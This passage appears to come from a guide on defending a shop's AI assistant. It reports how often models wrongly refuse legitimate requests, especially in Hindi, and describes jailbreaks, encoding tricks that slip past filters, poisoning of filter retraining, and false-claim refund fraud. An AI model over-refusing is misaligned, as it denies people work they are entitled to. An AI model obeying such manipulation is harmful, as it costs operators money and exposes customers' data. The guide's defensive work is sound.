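The cost to honest users depends on what they ask about. With GPT-4, the combined defence wrongly blocked 1.9% of ordinary prompts and 26.3% of the 60 borderline ones. If blocks were independent, the chance that an honest ten-message session would reach each limit is:

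| Honest user's prompts | One block ends the session | Three blocks end the session |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17% | 0.07% |
| Borderline | 95% | 51% |

The 0.07% is probably too optimistic because it assumes that blocks are independent, and a customer who gets a refusal will often ask the same thing again in slightly different words. When a customer reaches the limit, the shop could turn off tools for that session or offer a member of staff, and suspend the customer only after a person has reviewed the case.

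An operator that counts only refusals could also miss that its answers to honest users have become less helpful. With the long protective instructions, GPT-4's typical answer was about 15% shorter than with no defence, even when it didn't refuse.

### Patching after the first few attacks

An operator that spots a successful attack can try to block similar ones before they spread. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a filter could adapt to six kinds of jailbreak from one successful example of each. A language model first wrote many variations on each example, covering different harmful requests. The researchers then retrained the filter on these variations and on harmless messages.

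After retraining, the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds fell by 99.6%. For attacks altered to get past a defence, for example by using a different code to disguise the request, it fell by 93.6%. Without the variations used in retraining, about 12% of attacks succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with them. Refusals of harmless messages rose only slightly. Search patterns that a model wrote to match the attacks also worked well on the original kinds, but lost more of their effect than retraining did on the altered ones.

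Peng and colleagues prepared the altered attacks in advance, so none was designed to get round the patched filter. Their method also assumes that the operator can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards and tolerate a few before the patch is ready. They warn that it may be inadequate when a single reply can do serious harm. The lamp shop could use the method against requests for free code. If the assistant has revealed a customer's address, the shop should turn off order lookup at once and repair the function.

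The method also works better for some kinds of abuse than others. Variations on a false claim that a manager approved a discount would look much like messages from customers who really had approval, so a filter trained on those variations would block both.

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) later showed that attackers can corrupt the retraining so that the new filter blocks harmless messages or misses harmful ones. A person should therefore review the examples used in a patch, and the operator should repeat its usual tests before using the new filter.

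### Who gets turned away

Over-refusal in narrow assistants varies widely between models. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) instructed each model to act as 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. They asked each assistant 50 legitimate questions in each of three languages, along with thousands of off-topic ones. They also disguised the off-topic questions to look relevant.

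| Model | Legitimate questions refused, English | Chinese | Hindi | Disguised off-topic questions answered, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 0.7% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 64.2% |
| Qwen-3 (30B) | 15.4% | 23.4% | 28.6% | 76.1% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 26.3% | 20.8% | 28.9% | 81.8% |
| Mistral (24B) | 26.9% | 29.4% | 51.1% | 23.6% |

Mistral was best at refusing disguised questions, but it also refused about half the legitimate ones in Hindi. Stronger models did well on both. In English, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.2% of legitimate questions and answered 4.8% of disguised ones. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gaps between languages may have narrowed since.

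Reminding a model of its instructions after each question can make over-refusal worse. With such a reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 43.4% of legitimate English questions, up from 3.3%, while GPT-5's refusals rose only from 1.0% to 1.8%. Mistral with the reminder refused 20% of legitimate questions in English and 81% in Hindi. An operator that tested the change only in English would have missed most of the over-refusal.

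After launch, a low overall rate of wrong refusals can hide a high rate in one language. Suppose 98% of questions are in English and 2% are in Hindi. If the assistant wrongly refuses 1% of the English questions and half of the Hindi ones, the overall rate is still only about 2%. Operators should therefore count refusals separately for each language.

*CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, says that wrongful refusals do the most harm to elderly people, non-native speakers and people with disabilities. Someone asking about health benefits might, for example, set off a topic filter by mentioning controlled substances. The paper estimates from published error rates that stacking the design's seven layers of defence would block 7.8% of legitimate requests, which it calls unacceptable. In the revised design, a single alarm raises a risk score instead of blocking the request, which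 brings the estimate below 3%. Nobody has measured either figure on real users.

Filters can also block harmless questions about security or ones that contain alarming words. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its filter wrongly flagged 4.8% of a set of harmless prompts with words such as "kill", which can mean stopping a computer program. Shire and Kim's better detector blocked 31% of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. Training it on more harmless examples cut its errors on similar artificial prompts from 48% to 0.1%, but barely changed its errors on the public ones. The lamp shop should therefore test its filters on its own customers' questions, such as how to kill the power before changing a fitting.

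In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), people rated refusals with an explanation better than refusals without one on all seven measures, though they still much preferred an answer. The lamp shop's assistant can explain that it only handles lamps and orders and offer a link to a member of staff, but it shouldn't mention which claim would have got the user a bigger discount.

### What to log and how long to keep it

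After a bad refund, the operator needs to reconstruct what the model received and what the software did. The cause may lie outside the customer's messages, in a planted review or a forged history. A useful log therefore contains the full text sent to the model, every tool call and its result, any alarms, and the reply as the customer saw it. It should also record the versions of the model, system prompt and filters.

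Reading unflagged messages at random is a poor way to find attacks that the detector missed. In the earlier example, the detector missed 100 attacks, and staff who read 1,000 unflagged messages would have only about a one in ten chance of finding any of them. Business records are a better place to start. For instance, if a customer enters a discount code that the shop never issued, staff can check that customer's chat to see whether the assistant invented it.

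These logs contain names, addresses and anything else customers type. Data protection law in the EU and the UK requires operators to have a purpose for keeping personal data and to delete it once they no longer need it for that purpose, but sets no single period for all chat logs. The lamp shop might keep ordinary conversations for 30 days and disputed ones until the dispute is settled, then keep only totals. The drawback of a short period is that a customer may demand a promised discount two months later, after the shop has deleted the transcript that would have settled the matter.

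Operators can keep logs for longer if they remove personal details, but automatic removal is imperfect. Before publishing their game data, Pfister and colleagues ran a detector for details such as email addresses and phone numbers. It flagged about 700 prompts, a language model narrowed these to 78, and human reviewers found 33 real cases among them. The researchers didn't search for names, because players had invented so many characters. A shop's logs would contain far more personal data, including real names. The shop could replace names and account numbers with codes and store the key separately, so that investigators can still link conversations by the same customer.

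### Turning an incident into a test

Suppose the lamp shop's assistant normally pays about 10 small refunds a day, and one evening it pays 30 in an hour. The software turns off the refund tool and sends new requests to staff. At $40 each, the shop has lost at most $1,200. Staff then save the relevant logs before the usual deletion date and find that the customers all claimed their parcels had never arrived.

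They should next search for other refunds with the same reason, including any from before that evening. Searching for one customer's wording would miss people who told the same story differently. If an incident exposed personal data, the shop would also have to find out whose, and might have to notify the regulator.

The cause in this case is that the refund function accepted the customer's word about delivery. The shop can change it to check the delivery company's record and send unclear cases to staff. It then adds several tests:

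- a direct request to the function for a refund on a delivered parcel, which must fail every time
- the original conversations, replayed in full, and new versions with different wording and in other languages
- conversations with honest customers whose parcels really are missing, who should still get their money.

Once the repaired assistant passes these tests, the shop can turn the tool back on with a lower daily limit, then raise the limit if refunds stay normal for a few weeks.
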